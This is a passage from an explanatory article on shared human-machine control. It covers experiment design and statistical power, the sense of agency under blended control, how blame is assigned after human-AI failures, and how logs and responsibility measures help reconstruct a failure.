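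A test of adaptive weighting should also record w at every moment, along with both inputs. If the person applies no opposing torque, they may agree with the machine or may have let go, and a grip sensor could show which. Recovery time should run until the vehicle or robot is back on a safe course, since a quick first reaction may be the wrong one.

### How many people?

Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on shared control. Of these, 41 had fewer than two participants, usually because they included no user study or only an informal demonstration. The rest had a median of 10 participants. The most common measure was the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about workload.

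Ten people can be enough to reveal a large effect. If each person tries both systems, the number needed for 80 per cent *power*, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, is roughly:

number of people = 7.85 / d² + 2

Here d is the average difference between the two systems divided by the standard deviation of the individual differences. The formula assumes the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Under it, a test needs 10 people to detect a difference of one standard deviation, 34 for half a standard deviation and 128 for a quarter.

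Suppose the time saved with the adaptive weight differs from person to person with a standard deviation of 8 seconds. An experiment with 10 people would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average saving of about 8 seconds, but it would take 34 people to have the same chance of detecting a saving of 4 seconds. If the true saving were 4 seconds, an experiment with 10 people would detect it only about 29 per cent of the time. The measured saving in that experiment would have to be at least 5.7 seconds to be significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the true saving by over 40 per cent.

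The difference between an adaptive weight and a well-chosen fixed one is probably smaller than the difference between having help and having none, so detecting it takes a larger experiment. Comparing the adaptive weight with all four other arms also creates four chances of a false positive. A standard correction raises the number of people needed to detect a difference of half a standard deviation from 34 to about 48. More runs per person reduce the noise in each person's score but can't show how much the benefit varies in the wider population.

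Rare failures are the hardest to test. A first failure can surprise a person only once, so each system needs a different group of people. If half of the people crash with one system and a quarter with another, detecting the difference takes about 58 people in each group. George and colleagues avoided this by repeating the failure in every automated run and warning drivers to expect mistakes, but those drivers were probably more alert than drivers whose car rarely fails.

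The experiments also need to last longer. Hagenow and colleagues found that most sessions took less than an hour, which gives people and adaptive systems little time to change their behavior. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teams and likewise called for studies that follow teams over time in real settings. Performance was the most common subject of the reviewed studies, followed by trust.

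### Feeling in control

People may reject a system that works well if they no longer feel in control of it. Psychologists call this feeling of control the *sense of agency*, the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world.

*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* tested blending with 24 people, who steered a robot arm towards objects while their input and the robot's were combined at fixed weights. As the weight on human input fell from 1 to 0, the arm took shorter paths but people felt less in control.

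*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) reports two experiments, each with 30 people, who used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. The software reduced their distance from the centre by a set percentage, which amounts to blending their position with the correct one and giving theirs a weight of w. People felt more in control at w = 0.67 than without help. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those without help at weights from 0.34 down to 0.1, and were lower only at 0.05 and 0.

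One possible explanation is that people could take credit for the help because Ueda and colleagues didn't tell them about it. But their paper cites an earlier experiment in which assistance increased the sense of agency even when people knew about it. The visible mismatch between a person's command and the robot's movement, which the robot-arm study measured as the angle between the two, may also matter. If the person pushes straight ahead and the machine pushes right at the same speed, the angle is 18 degrees at w = 0.75 and 72 degrees at w = 0.25.

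Software can calculate this angle continuously, and larger angles went with a weaker sense of agency. However, giving the machine more control also makes the angle larger, and the study did not separate the two effects. A test of adaptive weighting could separate them by comparing moments with the same weight but different angles.

People may not notice small changes in weight. When participants in the robot-arm study compared pairs of runs, most couldn't distinguish weights that differed by 0.1, but more than half gave the right answer when the difference was 0.2 or more. When they could set the weight with a dial, they left it unchanged throughout two-thirds of the runs. Just over half of all runs had an average weight close to 0.5, where the dial started. The starting value may therefore have a large influence even when people can change it.

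### Who gets the blame

When a person and an automated system fail together, people often blame the person, even if that person had little chance of preventing the failure. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) had 250 people read about a car that suddenly asked its driver to take over and then crashed. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more responsible than the manufacturer.

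Readers recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed them about 10 points more than attentive ones. They put about as much blame on drivers whose minds had wandered as on drivers who had chosen to use the entertainment system. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) uses the researcher Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this tendency to put too much blame on the nearest human operator.

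Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found something similar in bank lending. In four studies, 1,801 people judged errors, such as discriminatory loan decisions, where it was unclear which of two teammates was at fault. They rated a person who worked with an AI 7 to 14 points out of 100 more responsible than a person who worked with another human, even when they imagined themselves as that person. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to people seeing the AI as less autonomous.

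The result can reverse when people judge a human or a machine driver separately. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read about crashes caused by either a human or a machine driver, and they blamed the machine more for the same mistakes. Surveys about fully automated cars are therefore a poor guide to who gets blamed when control is shared.

### Reconstructing a failure

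If a system uses a hard switch, its log shows who had control at each moment. A driver given control 1.2 seconds before a crash would formally be in control, but would have less than half the average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found across 129 studies. The log should also include warnings and what the display showed, so that investigators can judge whether the driver had a fair chance to respond.

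Errors are much harder to trace to the person or the AI when their inputs are blended. If a vehicle steered straight into an obstacle, both inputs might have been 0 degrees, or one might have been 20 degrees left and the other 20 degrees right with equal weights. The system needs to log both inputs, the weight, the measurement that set the weight and the final command at every update. With haptic shared control, it should also log both torques and the wheel angle, because the weight depends partly on how firmly the person holds the wheel.

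Investigators can then calculate what each input would have done alone:

| Person's input alone | Machine's input alone | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | The rule that combined them |
| Safe | Unsafe | The machine, and why it had so much control |
| Unsafe | Safe | The person, and why they had so much control |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Both inputs |

This works best for a single moment, because people adjust their input to the help they get. In the earlier example with w = 0.25, the person had to turn the joystick to 24 degrees to make the vehicle steer 6 degrees. Replaying that input with w = 1 would steer the vehicle 24 degrees, which the person never intended. Testing the person alone can give investigators a better idea of what that person would have done without the machine.

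Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a similar comparison for deferral. They ask whether the same mistake would have happened if a person had decided every case. They hold the person responsible only if it would have and the AI had handed the case over. Otherwise, they hold the AI and whoever designed the deferral rule responsible. This doesn't transfer directly to blending, which has no single moment when the AI hands over the decision.

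It is also possible to measure how much a person contributes over many cases. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use this formula for a person who decides with advice from a machine:

person's share of responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the person's decision, in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left once the machine's advice is known. The person's share is H(X|Y) divided by H(X). Suppose the machine raises an alarm in half of all cases, and the person follows its advice 90 per cent of the time, whether or not there is an alarm. The person's share is then 47 per cent. If they follow the advice 99 per cent of the time, their share falls to 8 per cent.

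In two experiments, these calculated shares correlated strongly with how people behaved and how responsible they felt. Douer and Meyer conclude that a person's contribution will be small when the machine is much more capable, even if the person formally has a major role. But the measure captures only how independent the person's decisions are, so someone who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would get a share of 100 per cent.
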